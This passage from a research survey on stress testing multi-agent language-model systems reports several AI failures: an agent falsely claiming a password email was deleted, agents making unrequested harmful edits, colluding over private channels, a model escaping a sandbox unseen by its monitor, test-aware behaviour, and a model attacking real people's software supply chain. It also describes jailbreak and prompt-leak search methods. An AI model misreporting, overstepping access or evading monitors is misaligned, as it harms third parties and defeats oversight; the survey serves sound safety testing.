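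Zhang and Yang deal with this by running $N$ searches in parallel from different starting instructions. At each step they simulate every instruction $M$ times, take the one with the best average, and simulate it $P$ more times. If the result beats all earlier steps, every search receives the successful transcripts. A step therefore costs

$$NM + P$$

simulations. With 20 searches, two runs each and ten further runs (invented figures), that makes 50. Giving every instruction the same 12 runs would take 240. The extra runs guard against choosing an instruction that was merely lucky.

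With GPT-4.1 mini as all three agents, the first attack search raised the average leak score from 3.4% to 76.0%. The researchers then searched for better instructions for the holder, which lowered the score to 2.5%. A second attack search raised it to 42.2%, and a second defence lowered it to 7.1%.

The holder's new instructions stopped almost every attack already found, but a fresh search often found attacks that defeated them. A team that only reran its recorded failures after each fix would have greatly overestimated how well the fix worked. The findings also carried over unevenly between models. The second set of attacks scored only 6.8% when the larger GPT-4.1 acted as the holder.

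### Simulated commons and markets

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) varies one rule of a game. Three agents hold a total of 12 units of resources and choose how much to contribute to a common fund, which must reach a threshold. If the fund falls short, the rule determines who is eliminated: nobody until the last round, an agent drawn at random, an agent chosen by vote, the poorest agent, or the richest.

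Chen could test every combination, so no search was needed. Twelve units can be divided among three agents in 19 ways if the order of the agents does not matter, and with 12 possible thresholds that gives 228 situations. Five rules and seven language models bring the total to 7,980 combinations. Chen played each a few times, for 33,924 games in all.

Changing only the rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The safest rule also depended on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro did best under the rule that put the richest agent at risk, which eliminated 9% of them on average. The same rule was the most dangerous for four of the other six models, and it eliminated 58% of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. A rule that an operator certified as the safest with one model could therefore be the most dangerous after a switch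 to another.

One of Chen's experiments shows why the length of a run matters. Under the rule that eliminates the poorest, GPT-5.1 agents let the elimination happen in 81% of single-round games when the prompt named who would bear the loss, and in 22% when it did not, although the payoffs were identical. Over repeated rounds, the agents worked out the hidden rule by watching who disappeared, and the benefit of anonymity wore off, so a single-round test would have wrongly suggested that anonymity solved the problem.

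A full grid like this is possible only because the game is tiny. With 100 agents still averaging four units each, there would be more than 10¹⁸ ways to divide the resources, before counting thresholds or rules.

Other simulations have more agents or more developed markets, but they adapt for purposes other than finding failures. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) runs 20 agents for 25 rounds and replaces removed agents with new ones, whose instructions are altered copies of existing agents' instructions. This evolution is part of what the paper studies and does not steer the market towards failure. The paper also notes that its random seeds do not control all of the model's randomness. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) adapts its simulated marketplace to train agents to resist price collapses and fraudulent listings.

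*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) comes closer to stress testing a market. Language-model agents react to news and look for ways to exploit a digital currency, producing scenarios the researchers had not written in advance. Each step with these agents takes 45 to 90 seconds, so for the 1,200-run experiments the researchers replaced them with simple programs that imitate their behaviour using about a thousandth of the computation. These larger experiments cannot reveal failures that begin when one agent misreads what another has written.

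### Stress drawn from a stated distribution

The banking study in *When Stress Becomes Signal* defines an explicit probability distribution over its disturbances, which the other tools lack. Its method, CAFE, rates the intensity of contradiction, excess material, ambiguity and outdated information in each prompt from 0 to 1. For 500 stressed prompts, the researchers drew these intensities from normal distributions with means between 0.32 and 0.58. Five systems then wrote an assessment of a bank's risks from each prompt. One was a single agent, and the other four used specialists, a debate, a controller that could demand revisions, or several analysts whose answers another agent merged.

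Stress reduced the average quality score by about a third in every system. The single agent's score fell the least, by 31.8%, and the merged analysts' score fell the most, by 35.4%. Adding agents did not reduce the loss here, perhaps because they all received the same flawed prompt.

CAFE then measures how widely the effects of stress spread. The researchers fit a curve that predicts a system's scores from the four intensities. They run it backwards to ask what intensities would explain the scores that the system actually received. With the measure of spread they chose, the final figure compares two total variances:

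$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \operatorname{Var}(\hat{x}_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{4} \operatorname{Var}(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the intensity they set and $\hat{x}_i$ the intensity implied by the scores. A positive $G$ means that the system responded as though the prompts had varied more than they did. All five systems had a positive $G$. The researchers read this as a sign that the systems could later learn from stress, a possibility they leave untested. For a tester, $G$ describes the whole set of 500 prompts and does not pick out the ones that led to a dangerous assessment.

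AST could use the distribution directly to penalize unlikely prompts. A prompt one standard deviation above average on all four scales has a log-density 2 lower than a prompt at the average on all four, and at two standard deviations the difference is 8. A search with this penalty would look for the least unusual mixture of flaws that makes a system misjudge a bank.

An AST search needs fault probabilities that reflect normal operation, which a deliberately harsh test does not provide. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) injects faults into teams of agents at fixed rates. In one condition, each assignment of work goes to the least capable agent with probability 0.75. The faults come from random numbers with fixed labels, as Mahale recommends, so every system under comparison faces the same schedule. With these rates, an AST search would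 penalize a wrong assignment by only 0.29 and a right one by 1.39, so it would treat healthy runs as less likely than faulty ones.

### Coverage, attack success and likelihood

| Work | What varies | What guides the choice of tests | Role of likelihood | Agents | Length of a run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (AST) | Pilots' manoeuvres | Miss distance and likelihood | Part of the reward | 2 or 3 aircraft | Up to 50 steps | 2,000 runs per two-aircraft encounter |
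| Hui and colleagues (FLARE) | Models, temperatures, speaking order | Behaviour not seen before | None | Small teams, such as 4 | One task | Not reported |
| *ATLAS* | Attacks on an agent network | Attack success | Not the aim | Several | One attack objective | 5.7 queries per objective |
| Rosser and Foerster (AgentBreeder) | The scaffold's code | Reading score and unsafe answers | None | Depends on the scaffold | One question | About 100 scaffolds over 10 generations |
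| Zhang and Yang | One agent's instructions | How soon information leaks | None | 3 | One conversation | $NM + P$ simulations per step |
| Chen | Rules, resources, thresholds | Nothing, a full grid | None | 3 | Several rounds | 33,924 games |
| *When Stress Becomes Signal* (CAFE) | Flaws in the prompt | Nothing, random draws | Sets how often each flaw occurs | 1 to about 5 | One task | At least 9,350 model calls |

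Only the aircraft search in this table looks for the most likely failure. The others reward something different, so they would find different runs in the invented market.

Coverage can be a poor guide to how close a run comes to failure. In the run with a single outage in round 14, 51% of orders go through at the end, and the market comes within a percentage point of failure. But the buyers who wait and the sellers who hold back stock are doing what some agents do in any normal round. A fuzzer that counts the behaviours of single agents would mark this run as uninformative and lower its weight. Coverage works better for small applications before release, where the developer wants to find many different faults and most of them, like the director's loop, do not depend on rare events. The most likely failure in these applications occurs under ordinary conditions, so AST adds little.

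A search for attack success ranks disturbances only by $f(x)$, the share of runs in which a disturbance causes a failure. AST would multiply this share by the disturbance's probability, $p(x)$. Suppose a forged message freezes the market in 90% of runs but would arise by accident in only one run in ten million. The outage in round 14 occurs in one run in 73 and, as in the earlier example, might freeze the market 3% of the time. The search for attack success scores the message 30 times higher than the outage, whereas AST scores the outage more than 4,000 times higher than the message.

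Whether a search should favor likely failures depends on whether someone wants the market to fail. A rival who profits from a freeze will send the message that causes it deliberately, so the probability of that message arising by accident is no guide to the danger. On an open platform, a tester has reason to run both kinds of search, with and without likelihood, and keep the results separate. For a company that controls all 100 agents and worries mainly about outages and bad data, likelihood is usually the better guide to what to fix first.

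Test results from these tools are easy to mistake for estimates of how often failures occur in real use. *CART* (2026), which adapts its attacks on language models, spent most of its tests on two kinds of weakness that kept producing new variants, although the models failed most often on a third kind that it tested less. The paper describes the distribution of its tests as "not an estimate of real-world prevalence". The same caution applies to tree search guided only by failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to look for weaknesses in a single model, and it favours branches where the model fails on many of the proposed questions, however seldom users might ask them.

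"Most likely" can refer to how probable a fault is or to how probable a failure is once the fault has occurred. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which injects faults into the messages between agents, uses the phrase in the second sense when describing an older technique called lineage-driven fault injection. This technique targets the dependencies whose disruption is most likely to spoil the outcome. A tester still has to find out how often those disruptions occur.

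A search can also pursue both coverage and likelihood if the tester measures coverage by counting states of the whole market. The search could sort runs into bands by the share of orders filled at the end, and again by cause, such as an outage, a bad price feed or a large seller's decision. It would keep the most probable run found so far in each band and build new runs from it. This is quality-diversity search, and AgentBreeder's selection within groups is one version of it. The search would then keep the run with 51% of orders filled as a starting point for the next attempt, even though every agent in it behaved normally. Separate bands for separate causes would also counter AST's tendency to return the same type of failure repeatedly, and the number of bands would not need to grow with the market.

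## Failures observed when agents run together

A search can rank runs by how close they came to failure only if a program can recognise a failure. In the invented market, the program only had to count unfilled orders. Researchers who ran agents together and recorded what went wrong have found failures that are much harder for a program to recognise. Their studies bear on condition 4, that a program can compute whether a run failed and how close it came, and condition 6, that the system behaves in the simulator as it does in use.

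### Six agents on a live server

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases in detail, along with several attacks that the agents resisted. The aim was to show that these failures can happen, which takes only one example, so the paper gives no failure rates.

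In one case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. At least nine days later they were still doing so, and had used about 60,000 tokens. That is fewer than 300 tokens an hour, too few to exceed any sensible usage limit. The conversation even looked productive, since the agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work. It is hard to identify the message, or even the day, when it became a failure.

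People can also misjudge whether agents are stuck in a loop. In an earlier incident, an owner saw two agents replying back and forth, took it for an endless loop and shut one of them down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers designed the test after this incident.

Other failures were abrupt. A mail server stopped working after a researcher sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. One agent was asked to delete an email containing a password. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own mail client and announced that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A program that checks for failures therefore has to inspect the mailbox rather than rely on the agent's report.

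Humans started most of the agents' actions, so these cases are better evidence of what people can get agents to do than of how agents affect one another.

### Favours that break no rule

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies pairs of agents with separate tasks in the same code repository. Each agent can edit only the files it owns. If its task needs a change to the other agent's file, it is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer goes offline after the first two of twelve tasks. The file's owner can still make the change without review, although it earns nothing by doing so. In some tasks, called traps, the obvious version of the change breaks an absent team's service, but a safe version always exists.

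The researchers ran 400 of these twelve-task sequences with four models. In 58.8% of them, an owner did the other agent at least one such favour. On the trap tasks, 43.7% of favours broke the absent team's service. At most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours did harm, compared with up to 75.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. In a second benchmark, based on real open-source repositories, 95% of the sequences contained a favour.

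The owner had permission to make every one of these edits, so an audit of one agent's access rights would find nothing wrong. The damage appears only in the absent team's tests. To confirm that a favour had caused it, Choudhury and colleagues undid the favour and counted it as harmful only if the failing tests then passed. This check is nearly as clear-cut as measuring the distance between two aircraft. They used a judge model to read the messages and decide whether the other agent had asked for the favour or the owner had volunteered it, and they corrected unresolved labels by hand.

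### Collusion in words and in actions

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in groups of agents that divide up work, such as software tickets, hospital patients or meeting times. The agents discuss a plan, and then each makes its choices. A formula gives every agent a reward for the final allocation, so a program can compute each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have received by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If two agents have much lower regret than the rest, they may have gained at the others' expense. A judge model separately reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

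The researchers then gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. Across 19 models, the judge's rating rose by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage in regret rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. Both measures rose in a longer follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers had picked that model because it had already shown a large effect.

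Nakamura and colleagues conclude that private channels reliably produce collusive communication but not collusive actions. The communication may, however, be ordinary cooperation. In the message they print as an example of unprompted collusion, one agent claims a task, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The judge's scale defines a 2 as "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation", so a half-point rise could reflect an increase in such coordination.

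### Why the failure event is hard to define

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent applications into a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 failure modes in three groups. Some come from the system's design, such as an agent that disobeys its role or fails to recognize when to stop. Others arise between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent has said. The rest concern checking the work, such as finishing too early or verifying the result badly.

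A program can detect a few of these failures, such as an agent repeating a step, but detecting most of them requires knowing what the agent should have done. MAST also assumes that the agents share a task, so it counts withholding information as a failure, even though a seller in a market would normally withhold information from a rival.

Even without a shared task, a tester can write programs for many failures of a population:

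| Failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Deadlock | A program finds a circle of agents, each waiting for the next |
| Frozen market | A program counts unfilled orders |
| Lost funds | A program checks that all balances add up to the money put in |
| One item promised to two buyers | A program compares accepted offers with stock |
| Harm to an absent team | A program runs that team's tests with and without the change |
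| Some agents gain at others' expense | A program compares rewards, if the rules define them |
| Collusion in messages | A judge reads the conversation |
| An agent abandons its role | A judge compares its actions with its instructions |
| A disproportionate response, such as disabling email to hide one message | A judge weighs the action against the request |

The upper rows still require decisions about whom to count and when. If each of 100 agents loses 1% of its money to a faulty payment service, each loss may look minor on its own, so the program has to add them up. It also has to count parties outside the conversation, like the absent team in the repository.

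Deciding when to check for failure is just as difficult. The invented market fails if most orders go unfilled in the last five of 20 rounds. This test misses a freeze in rounds 8 to 12 that clears by round 15, as well as one that would have begun in round 25. Longer runs would catch the later freeze, but every extra round requires 100 model calls, and a nine-day conversation suggests that some failures would outlast any practical run. For slow failures, the tester could count a condition that leads to harm, such as a background process with no end date. One agent on the live server created two such processes when a researcher asked it to monitor a file.

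### How a search exploits a judge's errors

Nakamura and colleagues compared their judge with three people on 36 conversations, using three questions about collusion. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The judge's correlation with the median human rating was 0.67 on whether collusion had occurred, but 0.37 on whether agents had tried to tamper with others' decisions on other channels. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.37 means the judge and the humans ordered about 69% of pairs of conversations the same way, compared with 50% for guessing.

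The people also disagreed with one another, and on two of the three questions a single person matched the other two somewhat better than the judge did. The researchers could not rule out that the judge was as good as a person, but 36 conversations are too few to show that it was.

Judges that look for misconduct also miss some of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the test runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed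 the most complicated steps. In separate work, UK AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and it still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Occasional errors by the judge are a nuisance for a tester who runs the system at random and reads the flagged runs. They are a worse problem for AST, which searches for the most probable run that counts as a failure. The most probable runs are ordinary ones, so the search tends to favor ordinary runs that the judge has wrongly flagged.

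Suppose a judge model, rather than a count of orders, decides whether the invented market has frozen. It recognises every real freeze but also flags 2% of healthy runs. A run with no outages has a log-probability of −0.4, so with the failure bonus of 100, a false alarm on such a run has a return of 99.6. The real failure, with outages in rounds 14 and 15, has a return of 91.8. A search that tries 200 runs without outages has a 98% chance of hitting at least one false alarm, and it will then report a healthy run as the most likely failure.

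Repeating each run and averaging does not solve this. With the score suggested earlier for runs that cannot be replayed, $\log p(x) + \log f(x)$, the quiet market gets $-0.4 + \log 0.02 = -4.3$ and the real failure gets −8.2. The real failure comes out ahead only if the judge's false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ on quiet runs satisfies

$$\varepsilon < \left(\frac{0.02}{0.98}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2401} .$$

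The tester would need about 7,200 healthy runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a judge is this accurate. Rarer failures require a more accurate judge. If two judges each flag 2% of healthy runs and their errors are independent, both will flag the same healthy run 1 time in 2,500, which is just enough here. But two language models that read the same ambiguous message will often misread it in the same way.

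The problem gets worse if the search can influence what the agents write, because it may then find wording that causes the judge to make mistakes. An attacker can do the same when one classifier is used both to train and to grade it. FLARE also relies on judge models, and it avoids the bias towards ordinary runs only because it ignores likelihood.

It is safer to detect failures with a program and then use the judge to sort them by cause. Where only a judge can recognise the failure, people should read the runs at the top of the list before anyone acts on them. This will expose false alarms but will not recover failures the judge missed.

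### Measures of how close a market came to failure

For the invented market, the obvious miss distance is the share of orders filled. This share fell further with each added outage, so the search could use it to move towards the freeze.

Now suppose the market has 50 sellers, one of them large. When an outage makes the small sellers hold back, the large one fills their orders from its stock. Buyers notice nothing until the stock runs out, which takes three outages in a row, in rounds 13 to 15. An alternative measure is the concentration of trades,

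$$H = \sum_i s_i^2 ,$$

where $s_i$ is seller $i$'s share of all trades. $H$ is 0.02 if 50 sellers trade equally and 1 if one seller makes every trade. Taking $100(1 - H)$ as the miss distance, four invented runs of this second market would score as follows:

| Outages | Orders filled, last five rounds | Large seller's peak share of trades | $H$ | Return, using orders filled | Return, using concentration |
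|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 10% | 0.03 | −45.4 | −97.8 |
| Round 14 | 95% | 30% | 0.10 | −49.3 | −94.3 |
| Rounds 14 and 15 | 94% | 60% | 0.36 | −52.2 | −71.9 |
| Rounds 13 to 15 | 10% (failure) | 90% | 0.81 | 87.9 | 87.9 |

The share of orders filled stays flat until the collapse. If it guides the search, each outage before then lowers the likelihood score by 3.9 points and brings almost no gain, so the search learns to avoid outages. It may do worse than plain sampling, which would hit these three outages about once in 125,000 runs. If concentration guides the search instead, the return rises with every outage, which leads the search toward the failure.

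In the original market, $H$ does not detect the failure, but the other measure does. All the sellers hold back together, so trades remain evenly spread and $H$ stays near 0.02 even as the market freezes. Neither measure works for both markets, and the tester does not know in advance which kind of market they are testing.

The flat measure fails in the second market because a reserve absorbs the damage. The mail server on the live system probably had the same weakness. A test that only checked whether messages still arrived would have given little or no warning before the server stopped, but free storage would have fallen with every email. A tester can therefore list whatever the system could run out of, such as stock, cash, storage or time before a deadline, and track how much remains. The large seller's stock would be a better guide than concentration, which can also rise because one seller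 is good at its job.

A measure can also rise steadily without a matching rise in harm. Nakamura and colleagues had some agents spread false claims that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. When all the liars targeted the same colleague, the other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, but the quality of the final schedule often changed much less. When each liar targeted a different colleague, fewer agents believed the claims, but the schedule's quality fell more. A search that used false belief as its miss distance would have ranked the less harmful campaign higher.

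Regret is more closely tied to the outcome, but finding the best possible allocation by trying them all is infeasible for 100 agents with three options each. Nakamura and colleagues also allow a comparison that needs less computation, with the same system's result in normal operation. In the market, this would mean comparing a run with the average of several runs without outages. However, their formulas cover only a single round of decisions and leave out memory and delayed effects, which cause the market's problems.

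The practical approach is to use several measures and keep the best runs on each. An irrelevant measure wastes some of the budget but cannot cause a failure in a run that would otherwise have none. Testers can also train a model to predict how close a run is to failure, as the next section describes.

### Agents that recognise a test

ACAS X could not tell a simulated aircraft from a real one, but language models often look for signs that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release testing in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

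The 96% figure counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, not cases in which it believed this or behaved differently. A model that believes it is in a test may still act as usual. If the model suspected a test just as often in real use, its suspicion would not distinguish the two settings. The AISI evaluation also did not simulate a market, where most messages are about prices and deliveries.

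cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates noticing a test from being influenced by it. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, researchers used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model scored the results. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

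In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. It had wrongly reasoned that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often attacked there too, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a model that calls its victims simulated in a transcript might still have attacked people it believed were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure in any case.

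If agents in a simulated population suspect a test, the search could miss real failures or find ones that would not occur in use. The agents might deal more honestly than they would in use, so the search would miss collusion or fraud. They might also take risks because they think the money is not real, or become so cautious that they wait instead of trading and freeze a market that would have kept going. Suspicion probably matters less for failures that come from confusion, such as two agents stuck in a loop, since an agent cannot avoid a mistake it does not recognise.

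If all 100 agents run on the same model, the same clue can make all of them suspect at once that they are being tested. They can also tell one another. If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a message that says the market looks like a test, the chance of at least one such message over 2,000 calls is 86%, and other agents may then record the remark in memory. A program could search the messages for such remarks, but it would miss suspicions that agents don't put in writing.

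Because AST favors probable disturbances, its runs stay close to normal operation. They therefore contain fewer strange events that might reveal the test than runs from a search for successful attacks. This helps only if the rest of the simulation is convincing. Agents called Buyer 17 and Seller 4, trading goods with no history, would raise suspicion even if no outage occurred.

A tester with access to a deployed system can measure the difference directly. The test program gives agents the same decision in two forms, one as the simulator presents it and one copied from real records with the names and details intact, and counts how often they buy, wait or haggle in each. It needs about 290 answers per form to reliably detect a change in haggling from 20% to 30%. The comparison covers only clues in the presentation, because a model may also recognise a copied record as part of a test.

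Agents can also behave differently in a simulator without suspecting that they are in one. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the shared channel in which agents could see one another's requests, the share of tasks with a favour fell from 86% to 20%. When they instead cut the owner's limit from 15 turns per task to eight, the share fell to 43%, and with four turns the favours disappeared. The agents could still help within four turns, since they did favours in 87% of tasks when explicitly told to. In the invented market, each agent calls the model once per round, which keeps the simulation affordable. If the deployed agents have time for a dozen calls, they may do one another favours that the simulated agents do not.

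## Estimates of how likely a rare failure is

AST returns the most probable failing run it found. Engineers can use that run to decide what to fix first, but an operator deciding whether to open the market also needs to know how often it will freeze. Even small probabilities matter if a system runs often enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million per query will appear about once a day in a service that handles a million queries a day.

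### The most likely path and the total probability

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of disturbances $x$, and $f(x)$ the share of runs with those disturbances that end in failure. The total probability of failure is the sum over all sequences:

$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) .$$

AST looks for the largest term in this sum, but that term can be a small part of the total. In the invented market, the runs with three outages were together about 23 times as probable as the two-outage run that AST would return.

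The gap can be much wider when failures start with text. Suppose the market freezes whenever a seller sends a message that buyers misread as a warning, and 5,000 different wordings have this effect. If each wording has a probability of 1 in 50 million per run, their total probability is 1 in 10,000. Suppose one particular combination of outages also freezes the market, with a probability of 1 in a million. That combination is 50 times as probable as any single wording, so AST returns it as the most likely failure. Yet misread messages cause about 99% of the freezes, so fixing only the outages would prevent about 1% of them.

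Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise separate estimating how likely rare events are from exploring what they look like in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. A good estimate needs samples from all the important ways of failing, in roughly the right proportions, which a search for the single best run isn't designed to collect.

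### Plain sampling and splitting

The simplest estimate is the share of ordinary runs that fail. With $N$ independent runs, its relative error (the standard deviation divided by the true value) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{PN}} ,$$

so an error of 10% takes about $100/P$ runs. Take a better-built version of the market that freezes in one run in 10,000. Plain sampling would need a million runs, or two billion model calls. A tester who stopped after 10,000 runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no freeze at all.

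Engineers have used subset simulation for more than two decades to estimate how often structures fail. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester chooses a score that rises as a run approaches failure and sets a series of levels on it. The probability of failure is the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on up to failure. If each step has a probability of about 0.1, four steps give a failure probability of about one in 10,000.

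For a simulation that unfolds over time, the usual form is splitting. The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first level. About 100 do. The program copies those 100 states until it has 1,000 again, continues each copy with new random numbers, and counts how many reach the second level. After four rounds of this, it multiplies the four shares together. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives the usual approximation for the relative error with $M$ runs at each level:

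$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{1-p_k}{p_k M}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1000}} \approx 0.19 ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of passing step $k$. That is an error of 19% from 4,000 runs, and most of those runs are shorter than usual because they start partway through. Plain sampling would need about 278,000 runs for the same accuracy, so splitting saves a factor of about 70. Setting 4,000 runs against a million would overstate the saving, because the million runs give a smaller error.

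The error also depends on the number of levels. If the tester divided the 4,000 runs between two levels, each with a probability of 0.01, the error would rise to about 31%.

The 19% error is correct only if the runs are independent, but copies of the same state share everything that happened before the copy. Even if all copies are equally likely to freeze, the roughly 100 runs that finally freeze will descend from only about 37 of the original 1,000. Usually some copies are more likely to freeze than others, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a freeze is possible only if the large seller starts a run badly short of stock, which is true of five runs in 1,000 on average. By chance there might be three such runs or eight, and the final estimate rises and falls with that number. This alone adds a relative error of about 45%, and making more copies at the later levels would not reduce it.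 The tester can detect the problem by repeating the whole procedure several times from new starting runs and comparing the estimates.

### Learned distance scores

Splitting works only if the score rises before the failure, and the hand-made miss distances in the previous section sometimes stayed flat until the market collapsed. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the score from labelled examples. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that failures and harmless cases lie in different regions. A formula called a ruler then measures how far a new case lies towards the failures. The program sets each level so that about a tenth of the samples pass.

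The first test of SCARCE used a program that recognises handwritten digits, with random disturbances added to 100 images. On average, 0.40% of the disturbances caused a wrong answer. SCARCE's estimates were almost exact, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. However, SCARCE used around 670,000 queries per image, compared with a million for the plain sampling that supplied the reference values. The test therefore shows that learned scores can give accurate estimates, but not that they save much work.

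The second test concerned jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. A Qwen model attacked Llama 3.1 8B in 20-turn conversations on 2,016 topics, about half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies, and its internal activations supplied the embeddings. The best ruler was simply the position along the direction in which the embeddings varied most.

A high score on this ruler does not always mean a jailbreak, so the method needs a calibration step. Subset simulation estimates the probability of a high score, $P(A)$, and labelled examples then correct it:

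$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} .$$

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score high. If two market runs in 10,000 scored high, 40% of those were real freezes, and 80% of all real freezes scored high, the corrected estimate would be one freeze in 10,000 runs. But measuring precision and recall requires a collection of real failures, which the tester may not have.

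Wang and colleagues estimated how often jailbreaks occur among all of a model's users when only a small fraction $\eta$ are attackers. For values of $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.1, SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about ±28%, so the result shows only that the estimates agree with them within that uncertainty.

The test was also easier than the small probabilities suggest. Wang and colleagues assume that ordinary users cause practically no jailbreaks, and they multiply the attacks' success rate, between 5% and 25%, by $\eta$. Under that assumption, a tester could sample about 1,900 attacks, measure even the 5% rate to within 10% of its value, and multiply the result by $\eta$.

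The "fleet" of users in SCARCE is many separate people using one model. Nothing in one conversation affects another, so twice as many attackers produce twice as many jailbreaks. In a market, one false warning can spread through the messages and memories of other agents, so doubling the number of dishonest agents might have no effect or might freeze the whole market. SCARCE's rescaling by $\eta$ would therefore not work there.

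A score that had been among the best on handwritten digits was off by 57% on jailbreaks, and it stayed about 30% too low as the researchers raised the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000. More samples make an estimate steadier but do not correct a bad score. When the researchers switched to another style of attack, the best score still worked, but the error was about 42% with the old calibration and 2.9% with a new one. A tester using a learned score on a market would probably have to recalibrate it after changing the agents' model or the market's rules.

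When failures are rare, even a small fraction of ordinary queries crossing the threshold can also greatly inflate the estimate. At $\eta = 0.001$, there are about 1,000 ordinary users for each attacker, so the estimate doubles if an ordinary user's queries cross the threshold just one-thousandth as often as an attacker's. Occasional false alarms by a judge model cause the same problem in a search.

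SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence and under assumptions about the sampling, its running estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake for an operator about to open a market.

### Importance sampling

A tester can also simulate a distorted system in which failures are common, and then correct for the distortion. This is importance sampling. If $p(y)$ is the probability of run $y$ in the real system and $q(y)$ its probability in the distorted one, the estimate from $N$ distorted runs is

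$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. The ratio $p/q$ is the run's weight.

In the market, the tester could raise the probability of an outage in rounds 14 and 15 from 2% to 50% and leave the other rounds alone. Both outages then occur in one run in four instead of one in 2,500, and a freeze in such a run counts as 0.0016 of a failure. Given what has happened so far, the probabilities of the agents' replies are the same in both systems, so they cancel out of the ratio. The tester therefore doesn't need to know them, and the method works with hosted models.

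The estimate can miss failures that the distortion does not make more common. Suppose outages in rounds 5 and 6 would also freeze the market. In the distorted system, a run with those two outages and none in rounds 14 and 15 has a probability of only about 1 in 10,000, and it would count as 3.8 failures. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such run, so the estimate would usually be about half the true value, and the tester could not detect the error from the sample. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a tester who distorts the system towards the one failure that AST found may badly underestimate the total probability of failure.

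In 2024, Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how often random inputs would make a language model choose a particular next token. The following year, Jones and colleagues used extreme value statistics to extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to the far larger number that a deployed model receives. As Angell and colleagues explain, sampling enough answers would have taken too much compute, so Jones's team used the probability of one fixed answer as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. The resulting estimate doesn't count harmful answers that are worded differently.

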